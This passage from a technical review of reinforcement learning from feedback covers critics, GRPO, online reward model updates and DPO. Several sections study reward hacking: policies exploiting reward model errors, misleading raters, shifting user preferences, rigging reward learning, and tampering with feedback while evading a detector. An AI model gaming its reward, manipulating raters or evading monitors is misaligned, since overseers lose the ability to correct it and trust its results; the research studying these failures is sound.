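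Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003) reached the same insight independently in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, where the actor and critic learn at the same time. Their critic may have extra features as long as it can represent everything a compatible critic can. It must also learn faster than the actor, with the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinking toward zero, so that it has time to fit the current policy before the policy changes much. For example, if the actor's steps shrink like $1/k$ and the critic's like $1/k^{0.6}$, the critic's steps are about 16 times larger than the actor's after 1,000 updates and about 250 times larger after a million.

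Under these and some technical conditions, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero when the critic learns from complete outcomes. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient comes within any chosen distance of zero, provided the critic relies little enough on its own predictions. The guarantee is local, so a much better policy may exist. The guarantee also covers only the reward the system receives.

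Large neural networks rarely meet the first condition. Sutton and colleagues report a remark by Tsitsiklis that a critic may have to be linear in the actor's features to satisfy it. The second condition also matters in practice. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trained a critic for a simulated one-legged robot, with and without a slowly changing copy of the critic to supply the bootstrapped predictions. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled either way. When the policy was also learning, they diverged unless the copy changed slowly. A poor critic makes the policy worse, which in turn makes the critic's estimates less accurate.

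Training can still converge when the actor learns faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) proves this for the case where a table stores a separate value for every state. The reversed method resembles value iteration, another standard way of solving such problems, and performed about as well as the usual one in experiments.

Developers of language models use a version of the speed rule. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, gives the critic a learning rate 15 times the actor's and trains the critic for one pass through the data before the actor's first update. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 improved the critic's explained variance from -39 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A constant ratio doesn't satisfy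 Konda and Tsitsiklis's condition, so their theorem doesn't cover these systems.

### Why critics overestimate

Bootstrapping makes the optimizer's curse worse because each inflated estimate becomes part of the next target. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) described this for Q-learning, which learns only a critic and takes the action with the highest estimated value. If $n$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, one update overestimates by an average of $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

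The overestimate grows as updates repeat. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions, all rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update brings fresh errors from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54. The first update therefore overestimates by about 1.4, the second by 2.6 and the third by 3.8. The bias $b$ stops growing when

$$b = 0.9\,(b + 1.5388), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b \approx 13.85$$

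The overestimate of 13.85 is nine times the error from a single choice. If every estimate were 13.85 too high, the agent would still choose correctly, but the bias depends on the number of options. A path with only one action at each step has no bias. If that path is worth 10, the critic ranks it below a path worth 0 that has ten actions at each step.

Thrun and Schwartz analyzed an unfavorable case where the agent has five actions to choose from at each step and gets a reward of 1 at the end of a 60-step path. They expect learning to fail in this case unless the errors in the estimates stay below about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. With one type of network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no reward was greater than 1.

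An actor that improves in small steps has the same problem. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. The critic rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, but the second is actually at least as good. So if the critic does not underrate the second policy, it must rate the first at or above its true value. In two simulated walking tasks, they found that a standard critic's estimates were clearly higher than the rewards the policy went on to collect.

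When an actor follows a critic's overestimate, it collects lower rewards than the critic predicted, and these pull the estimate down. The correction may be slow or incomplete, since bootstrapped targets contain the critic's own errors, but it uses information from outside the critic. A frozen reward model's overestimates aren't corrected this way, because they are themselves the rewards the policy receives. In the earlier chatbot example, the emoji answer scores 2 every time the policy writes it, so the critic learns to expect a 2.

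### Two critics and the opposite bias

One remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with another. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, introduced this method and showed that it sometimes underestimates instead. In actor-critic systems, Fujimoto and colleagues found that it left some overestimation, because two critics that learn from the same stored experience make related errors. They therefore train the critics toward the lower of their two predictions:

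$$y = r + \gamma\,\min\{Q_1(s',a'),\ Q_2(s',a')\}$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the actor's next action. In the example with ten actions, if the actor picks the action that the first critic rates highest and the second critic's errors are independent, the lasting bias falls from +13.85 to about -0.4. With only one action, the lower of two unbiased estimates is still too low on average, and the lasting bias is about -5.1.

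Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors tend not to spread. But the policy may also avoid a good action and never collect the rewards that would correct the low estimate. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that the rule makes underestimation more likely, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a problem in its own right and tries to fix it.

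The benefit of the lower-of-two rule varied widely by task. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from their full method, a simulated four-legged robot's average return fell from 4,185 to 850, while a simulated running robot's rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. The full method also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. Removing that delay lowered the one-legged robot's return from 3,305 to 2,407 but made little difference to the running robot's.

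### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the system learns from recorded behavior and cannot try anything new. Developers might train on hospital records this way because experimenting on patients would be dangerous. If the critic overrates a treatment that doctors almost never gave, the policy shifts toward it, but no patient receives it, so there is no result to lower the estimate.

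A policy trained against a frozen reward model is in the same position as an actor trained against a separate critic. Under its assumptions, *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) proves that replacing the frozen reward model with a frozen value model gives equivalent policy updates as the two models' approximation errors vanish. Unlike a reward model that scores a whole answer once, a critic trained offline by bootstrapping also compounds its errors from step to step.

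*Conservative* critics lower their estimates for actions that the policy favors but the data rarely contains. One simple version adds a term to the critic's squared error that pushes down the estimates of the policy's actions and pushes up those of the recorded actions. If $\hat Q$ is the estimate without this term, $\mu(a)$ is the policy's probability of action $a$, and $\rho(a)$ is that action's share of the data, the result is

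$$Q(a) = \hat Q(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\rho(a)} - 1\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the chatbot example, the emoji answer makes up 0.1% of the data and 97% of the output of the most heavily optimized policy. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 lowers the critic's estimate for that answer from 2 to about -7.7, while the estimate for a refusal stays close to 1. The average reduction over the policy's actions is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, so this kind of critic applies the stricter distance penalty described earlier and holds back good but rare actions in the same way.

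### Critics for language models

Training methods for language models mostly use critics more cautiously than those for simulated robots do. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce noise in the policy's updates. The policy does not search for answers that the critic rates highly. If the method compares the final reward with the critic's prediction and does no bootstrapping, even a badly wrong critic does not change the average direction of the updates. A prediction made before the policy acts shifts every action's advantage by the same amount, and those shifts cancel on average because the action probabilities add to 1. *T1* uses its critic this way.

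With more bootstrapping, the critic's errors can bias the updates. According to the survey, one source of these errors is that developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is built to score finished answers, while a critic has to predict the result from an unfinished one. A full-sized critic also doubles the memory that training needs.

GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of answers. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one Ramaphosa answer with a score of 2 and three Zuma answers with 0.5, the average is 0.875 and the advantages after division are about 1.7 and -0.6. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO can't isolate the step of a long task that went wrong. The policy also learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, because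 every advantage is zero.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They approximate how closely an update from a batch of $B$ attempts points along the true gradient by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where 1 would be perfect. The noise scale $\nu$ matters less as the batch grows, but the bias that lowers $c$ remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bootstrapping critic gives a $c$ of 0.8 and a $\nu$ of 100, while GRPO has a $c$ of 1 and a $\nu$ of 1,000. With 100 attempts, the critic's updates score 0.57 and GRPO's 0.30. With 10,000 attempts, the figures are 0.80 and 0.95.

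The training runs mostly fit this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, and GRPO matched or beat every version at 1,024 and above. For agents working in a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO run matched GRPO using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342, but each terminal setting had only one training run. Wei and colleagues measured the gradients only in simulated control tasks. The "true" gradient in these comparisons is the gradient of the reward used in training, so following it more closely does not protect a policy from a bad reward.

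### One network or two?

Developers can also keep the critic but store it in the same network as the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that this saves computation but can cause interference, because features that help predict rewards may not help choose actions.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates the conflict with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent can choose an action knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its total reward it also needs to know how many parts are left. In tests on 16 video games, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. A separate critic still biased the actor toward situations that were informative for the critic's own predictions, which generally made performance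 worse.

Results with language models favor more sharing between actor and critic. In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one model to choose actions and predict rewards, reading each prediction from the model's outputs for two reserved vocabulary entries. On simulated household tasks, it succeeded 94.6%, 96.1% and 98.7% of the time at three model sizes, compared with 93.0%, 95.8% and 97.9% for PPO with a separate critic, and used 15% to 36% less peak memory. Interference between the two roles was still a danger. When the researchers stopped scaling down the critic's targets, success fell to 80.5% for the smallest model and 85.7% for the middle one.

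Some designs only partly separate the critic from the policy. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) attaches a small critic to the policy's network but prevents the critic's training from changing the shared part. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that a policy's internal activity contains information about how much reward it will get. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), one small critic did worse than a full-sized one, but two critics of 1.7 billion parameters successfully guided a policy of 14 billion. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses critics that generate text, which it found improve more with size than critics that output only a number.

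### What removing the critic changes

Removing the critic mainly affects the first of the five safety properties, that choosing should not inflate expectations. Without a critic, there is no learned forecast to build up bias through bootstrapping. But the scores stay inflated, because training still favors answers that the reward model overrates.

The second property, that small reward errors cause only small regret, improves only because a critic's errors can no longer misdirect training. The reward model's errors do as much damage as before. Removing the critic also does not give the policy a reason to ask people what they want, and it does not change whether the policy could gain by influencing their feedback or what information the judge has. Wei and colleagues gave their critics reference solutions or hidden tests that the policy could not see, but this information only improved the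 critics' forecasts and did not affect which answers earned a reward.

In the chatbot example, suppose GRPO samples five refusals that score 1, two plain harmful answers that score 0, and one emoji answer that scores 2. The group's average is 0.875, so the emoji answer's advantage is nine times that of a refusal.

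## Does updating the reward model during training restore the guarantees?

Updating the reward model while the policy trains can correct inflated scores soon after the policy starts to exploit them. This works only if each update brings in new information about the true reward, for instance from people or a program that checks answers. Even correct labels can ruin a reward model if nearly all are the same. Updating also allows a policy that affects the reward model's data to steer what the reward model learns, a danger that a frozen reward model does not have.

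### Why labels on the policy's own answers help

In the earlier chatbot example, the emoji answer makes up 0.1% of the policy's output before training and 97% after training with a $\beta$ of 0.1. A developer who labels 100 answers from the starting policy will probably see no emoji answers, while 100 answers from the trained policy will include about 97. After labels on the trained policy's answers lower the emoji answer's score from 2 to 0, a policy trained again with the same $\beta$ refuses almost every time.

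*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes the same problem for programs that learn to copy an expert. Suppose a program that has learned to steer a car makes a mistake 0.1% of the time in situations that the expert gets into. Its first mistake takes it off the road, where it has no training and gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 for 100 separate decisions at that error rate. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the expert's situations can add up to $T^2\varepsilon$ to the total loss over $T$ steps. If the program has the same error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the added loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert then takes over.

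Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels where the program needs them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each one, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

The argument for DAgger also applies to reward models. Let $r_n$ be the reward model in round $n$, $\pi_n$ the policy trained on it, and $\ell_n(r)$ the error that a reward model $r$ makes on answers from $\pi_n$. Developers have to fit $r_n$ before they can see those answers. A learning rule has *no regret* if its average error still approaches that of the best single reward model in hindsight:

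$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(r_n)\ \le\ \min_r \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(r) + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0$$

The best round is at least as good as the average round. So in at least one round, the reward model is nearly as accurate on its own policy's answers as the best single model would have been over all rounds. That round may not be the last, so developers need some extra labels to find it. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, but the loss for large neural networks generally is not.

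Accuracy on the policy's own answers is only half of what low regret requires. If $\pi$ has the highest average score under $r$, its true reward falls short of any other policy $\pi'$ by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^* - r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r^*]$$

Fresh labels reduce the second term, which measures how much the reward model overrates the policy's own answers. The first term measures how much the reward model underrates the better policy's answers. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers before training are a refusal that also offers other help, and the reward model scores this answer 0.5 when it deserves 1.5. With the emoji answer's score corrected and $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained policy writes the helpful refusal about once in 9,000 answers, so labels on its output would rarely reveal the mistake.

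*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) examines both kinds of error in learned models of how a system, such as a helicopter, moves. When developers fit the model only once, the guarantee depends on how well the data covers both the new policy and the policy they compare it with. Ross and Bagnell removed the dependence on covering the new policy by refitting the model in rounds, taking half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed source such as expert demonstrations. The equivalent for a reward model would be to label the policy's answers along with good answers from other sources.

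### Why later rounds of feedback achieve less

Fresh labels have helped in practice, as Ziegler and colleagues found for one of their summarization tasks. But repeated rounds of labeling eventually bring diminishing returns, because the policy rarely exploits the errors that remain.

Suppose the chatbot has five rare styles of harmful answer. Each starts at 0.1% of the output, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, when all of them deserve 0. In each round, people label some of the policy's answers, the developers correct the most common bad style, and the policy trains again with $\beta$ at 0.1:

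| Styles corrected so far | Refusals | Most common bad style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 84% |
| 1 | 15% | 74% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% |
| 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

The second correction adds 41 percentage points of refusals, and the fifth adds only 1. The fifth also needs more labels, because the worst style appears in most of the answers people label at the start, but by the last round they have to read about 80 answers to find one example. One example may not be enough, since labelers often disagree.

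Between rounds, the policy trains against a frozen reward model, so each round also has to end before the true reward starts to fall.

### Labels from checkers and stored critiques

People are too slow to label answers at every training step, but a program can do it for some tasks. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a program to update a reward model while small language models trained on mathematics. On a benchmark, 96% of the answers that a standard checking program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often fails to recognize an answer in an unexpected format. The program is therefore good for labeling answers as correct but not for labeling them as incorrect.

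The reward model in Cooper reads the question, a known correct answer and the policy's answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The training program picks one of the answers that the checker accepts.
3. A second language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result, and tries again if the checker doesn't reject the rewrite.
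4. The reward model trains to score the accepted answer above the rewritten one.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 38.5% accuracy on five benchmarks before training. Training against a frozen reward model lowered this to 24.8%, while Cooper, which updates the reward model during training, raised it to 42.7%. In a second experiment, with a Qwen model, the frozen reward model's scores rose to nearly 1 as the Qwen model's accuracy fell sharply. With Cooper, the scores stayed around 0.5, and the reward model remained about 89.7% accurate on a fixed test.

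Cooper gets new information about the true reward from the checker and the known answers. The Llama model reached 42.2% when trained on the checker's verdicts alone, so the updated reward model added only half a point. The wrong answers in step 3 are rewrites of correct ones rather than the policy's own mistakes. If the policy found a trick that never appeared in a rewrite, no label would directly mark it as wrong.

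Developers can also reuse human feedback. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a judge to write critiques of pairs of answers, some of which people have already critiqued. At each step, another language model measures how closely the judge's latest critiques match the stored human ones. A reward model learns from those measurements and from whether the judge preferred the same answer as people did. It then scores the judge's critiques of the remaining pairs. This reward model became less accurate as the judge changed when it was trained only at the start, but it stayed accurate with regular updates. The updates use only the stored human critiques and preferences, so nobody labels anything new during training. The full method lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and by 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

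### Games between the policy and the reward model

*Adversarial preference optimization* needs no labels on new answers. It sets the reward model against the policy, using a collection $g$ of good answers from people or a stronger model:

$$\min_r\,\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}[r(x,y)]$$

The policy is trained to raise its score, and the reward model to score the good answers above the policy's. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and another penalty keeps the reward model consistent with existing human comparisons. If the good answers are plain refusals, training lowers the reward model's score for the emoji answer as soon as the policy starts writing it often.

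All the new information comes from the good answers, which the method assumes are better than the policy's. If the policy produces a refusal that is more helpful than any of them, the reward model lowers its score too. Without the penalties, the game reaches equilibrium only when the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the good ones, so the policy learns to imitate the examples and is not rewarded for surpassing them.

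In another version of the game, the policy maximizes its lowest score over all the reward models that fit the existing labels. This is a form of the pessimism described earlier and adds no new information.

*Two-level* methods, such as PARL, account for the fact that changing the reward model also changes which answers the policy writes, and therefore which answers people label next. In game theory this is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and plans for the follower's response. Here the reward model leads and the policy follows. If $L(r,\pi)$ is the reward model's average error on answers from $\pi$, the problem is

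$$\min_r\ L(r, \pi_r), \qquad \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

When developers simply alternate between updating the two models, they ignore how $\pi_r$ depends on $r$. A two-level method includes that effect, which is expensive to compute because it requires differentiating through the policy's training. For squared error, with $e(y) = r(y) - r^*(y)$, the full derivative is

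$$\frac{dL}{dr(y)} = \pi_r(y)\left[\,2e(y) + \frac{e(y)^2 - L}{\beta}\right]$$

The first term corrects the score, but the second lowers the score of any answer with an above-average error, even if that score is already too low. Suppose the policy writes a plain refusal and a more helpful one equally often, and the reward model scores the plain one correctly but underrates the helpful one by 1. The first term contributes -1, which alone would raise the helpful refusal's score. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the second term contributes +2.5, so training lowers the score further. The policy then stops writing helpful refusals, and the reward model's measured error falls almost to zero because those answers no longer appear.

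Developers can avoid this by having the upper level maximize the true reward of the resulting policy instead of the reward model's accuracy, but people then have to judge that policy's answers. In both versions, all the new information comes from labels on new answers, and anticipating how the policy will change only affects how the reward model uses those labels.

### How correct labels can ruin a reward model

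Updating the reward model can fail even when a program labels every new answer. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to estimate, at each point in a solution, how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. An automatic verifier checked every finished solution, and the policy trained on both its results and the reward model's estimates. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, plain updates quickly drove the reward model's accuracy toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model.

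The problem was that the labels became unbalanced during reinforcement learning. Before then, the reward model had trained on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. During reinforcement learning, the policy solved some problems almost every time and others almost never. On an easy problem, a reward model can achieve a low loss by predicting success for every solution, without learning to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

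Gao, Chen and colleagues made two changes. Suppose the policy solves a problem in seven attempts out of eight. The first change adds the log odds of success, $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, to the reward model's score before converting the sum into a predicted probability. A score of 0 then predicts an 87.5% chance of success, so the reward model only has to learn how the solutions differ. The second change gives each correct solution a weight of 0.125 and the incorrect one a weight of 0.875, so the seven correct solutions together count as much as the incorrect one.

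If the reward model scores every solution 0 and we ignore a safety margin in the loss, either change alone gives the correct and incorrect solutions equal total influence on the scores. With both changes, the one incorrect solution has seven times as much influence as the seven correct ones combined. Each change stabilized training on its own, and using both worked best.

Unbalanced updates do not always cause a collapse. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 15.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks without the two changes and 16.7% with them. GRPO with only the verifier's verdicts reached 14.5%.

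Updating the reward model is riskier when the labels come from the policy itself. *Co-RL* (2026) describes a method that treats a model's most common answer as correct. Training increasingly reinforced wrong majority answers, and the labels became less accurate. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with the same blind spots.

### When a policy can steer what the reward model learns

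A policy can affect both which answers are labeled and what labels they get. If a chatbot's answer misleads the person rating it, the next reward model learns to reward misleading answers. An assistant trained to maximize user satisfaction might also shift the user's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*).

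*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this kind of steering. In the paper's model, a learning process takes the full history of an agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function.

- The process is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever the agent does.
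- It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change, and the agent's observations merely help it work out those facts.

In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history, $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which $R$ goes with each $\mu$.

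Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments. The counterpart has the same average reward function after every history, so it leads to the same optimal behavior.

Their main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker, which yields a reward of 10 if that is the right career, and becoming a doctor, which yields 1 if that is. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents would say:

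| What the child knows beforehand | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

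In the riggable case, the child asks the mother. Even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 whichever career was right, the child would still ask, because 9 is more than 1. The child would give up reward under both possible reward functions to end up with the easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem in which the mother's answer was correct. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided asking, so its reward function remained an equal mix of the two careers and it went straight for the banker's money. It calculated a reward of 4.9 for this, but the true reward was -0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 by acting as a doctor. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45, while an agent that asked the mother got 5.0.

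An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal so that it earns a reward when its opponent wins. The goal "white wins" has a probability of one half whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

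### Why a Bayesian learner gains nothing by steering

Suppose the true reward $\theta$ is fixed before the agent acts, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After an action $a$, the agent sees evidence $e$. Averaged over everything it might see, its new belief equals its old one:

$$\sum_e P(e \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid e, a) = P(\theta \mid a) = P(\theta)$$

The last step holds because the action cannot change a value that was already fixed. The agent can still choose actions it will learn more from, but it cannot expect them to shift its beliefs toward the reward function that is easiest to satisfy.

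In the earlier example of a human who wants either A or B, one of her actions raises the robot's probability that she wants A from 50% to 75%. She takes that action 60% of the time overall. The other 40% of the time, the probability falls to 12.5%, so the average is still 50%.

Suppose that A is easier for the robot, so it pressures her into giving the signal for A regardless of what she wants. A Bayesian robot takes the pressure into account, so its belief that she wants A stays at 50% and it has lost useful evidence. A learner that interprets her behavior as if there had been no pressure raises that belief to 75%.

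An ordinary reward model resembles the second learner because it fits the labels without modeling how the policy affected them. Standard training limits the danger somewhat, since it rewards the policy only for each answer's current score, not for raising the scores that future reward models will give. But if an answer misleads raters into scoring it highly, the next reward model gives similar answers high scores.

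The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the agent correctly predicts how its actions affect what people tell it, and only if there is a fixed $\theta$ to learn. If an assistant changes what its user wants, developers have to decide whether the old or the new preferences count.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers define the correct reward function as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For instance, they could tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still forge a note, but it would not learn from the forgery what the original would have contained.

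The developers then have to specify the default policy and much else in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. This conflicts with the main reason to keep updating a reward model, which is to let people correct mistakes they did not foresee.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy, *decoupled approval*, that does not require the agent to be Bayesian. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. It carries out one, and a person rates the other, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then changes only how likely the policy is to choose the rated action.

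Suppose the policy chooses equally often between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the recorded rating. If people rate the action the policy carries out, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the policy learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises half of each action's ratings by 10. Working then gets 6 on average and tampering gets 5, so the policy learns to work.

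The general proof takes one line. Let $k$ be the action that the person rates, $\delta(k)$ its correct rating and $c$ the amount added by tampering. The average policy update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last term separates into two factors because $c$ depends on the action the policy carried out and not on $k$. The second factor is always zero, so on average tampering does not affect the update.

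Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
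| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which gives the agent no reward for setting up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were probably more accurate than human ratings would be.

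Penalizing tampering directly worked much worse. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by a test agent, then used it to penalize a new agent during training. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

Decoupled approval gets new information from the person's ratings, and its guarantee requires tampering to change all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Suppose the person rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating only when the person is rating tampering. If the policy tampers half the time, tampering gets an average rating of 5, so the policy learns to tamper more. If it tampers only 5% of the time, the average is 0.5, so the policy learns to work. The method may therefore help if tampering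 is rare at the start.

Decoupling offers less protection when the answer itself misleads the rater. Even if a chatbot shows an answer only to a rater and not to its user, the rater still has to read it. The error in the rating then depends on the answer being rated, which the proof assumes does not happen.

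## Does Direct Preference Optimization avoid the problem by having no reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not avoid the problem. It has no separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities define an implicit reward, which can still be wrong. Under ideal conditions, DPO and the two-stage pipeline produce the same policy. In practice, DPO also overoptimizes, and in controlled experiments it did worse than training with a separate reward model.

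### Reading a reward off the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalized objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward under which a policy would be the best one:

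$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels. Putting this reward into the reward model's usual loss leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

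Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Each of the two terms in the brackets is an implicit reward.

In the South African example, the best policy writes the Ramaphosa answer 83% of the time, up from 20%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the implicit reward is 0.71 for that answer and -0.79 for the Zuma answer. These differ by 1.5, as do the reward model's scores of 2 and 0.5.

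Each training step raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A comparison gets more weight when the implicit rewards rank its two answers wrongly. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when both implicit rewards are 0, and falls to 0.18 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 1.5 higher than the other's. Training needs no reinforcement learning and no new answers from the policy. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

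### When the two routes agree, and when they don't

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and the two-stage pipeline have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum, and the policy network can represent the best policy. This holds for any amount of data. But if the comparisons leave gaps, many policies fit them equally well, and the two methods can produce different ones.

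*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. People compare two answers and prefer each half the time, while a third answer never appears in the data. If the starting policy writes the first two equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that writes each of them half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that almost always writes the third, as long as it writes the first two equally often.

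A two-stage pipeline has some protection here because it applies the KL penalty to answers the policy itself generates. If a reward model's scores all lie between 0 and 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy makes any answer at most $e^4$ (about 55) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. DPO's loss sets no such limit on answers that don't appear in any comparison.

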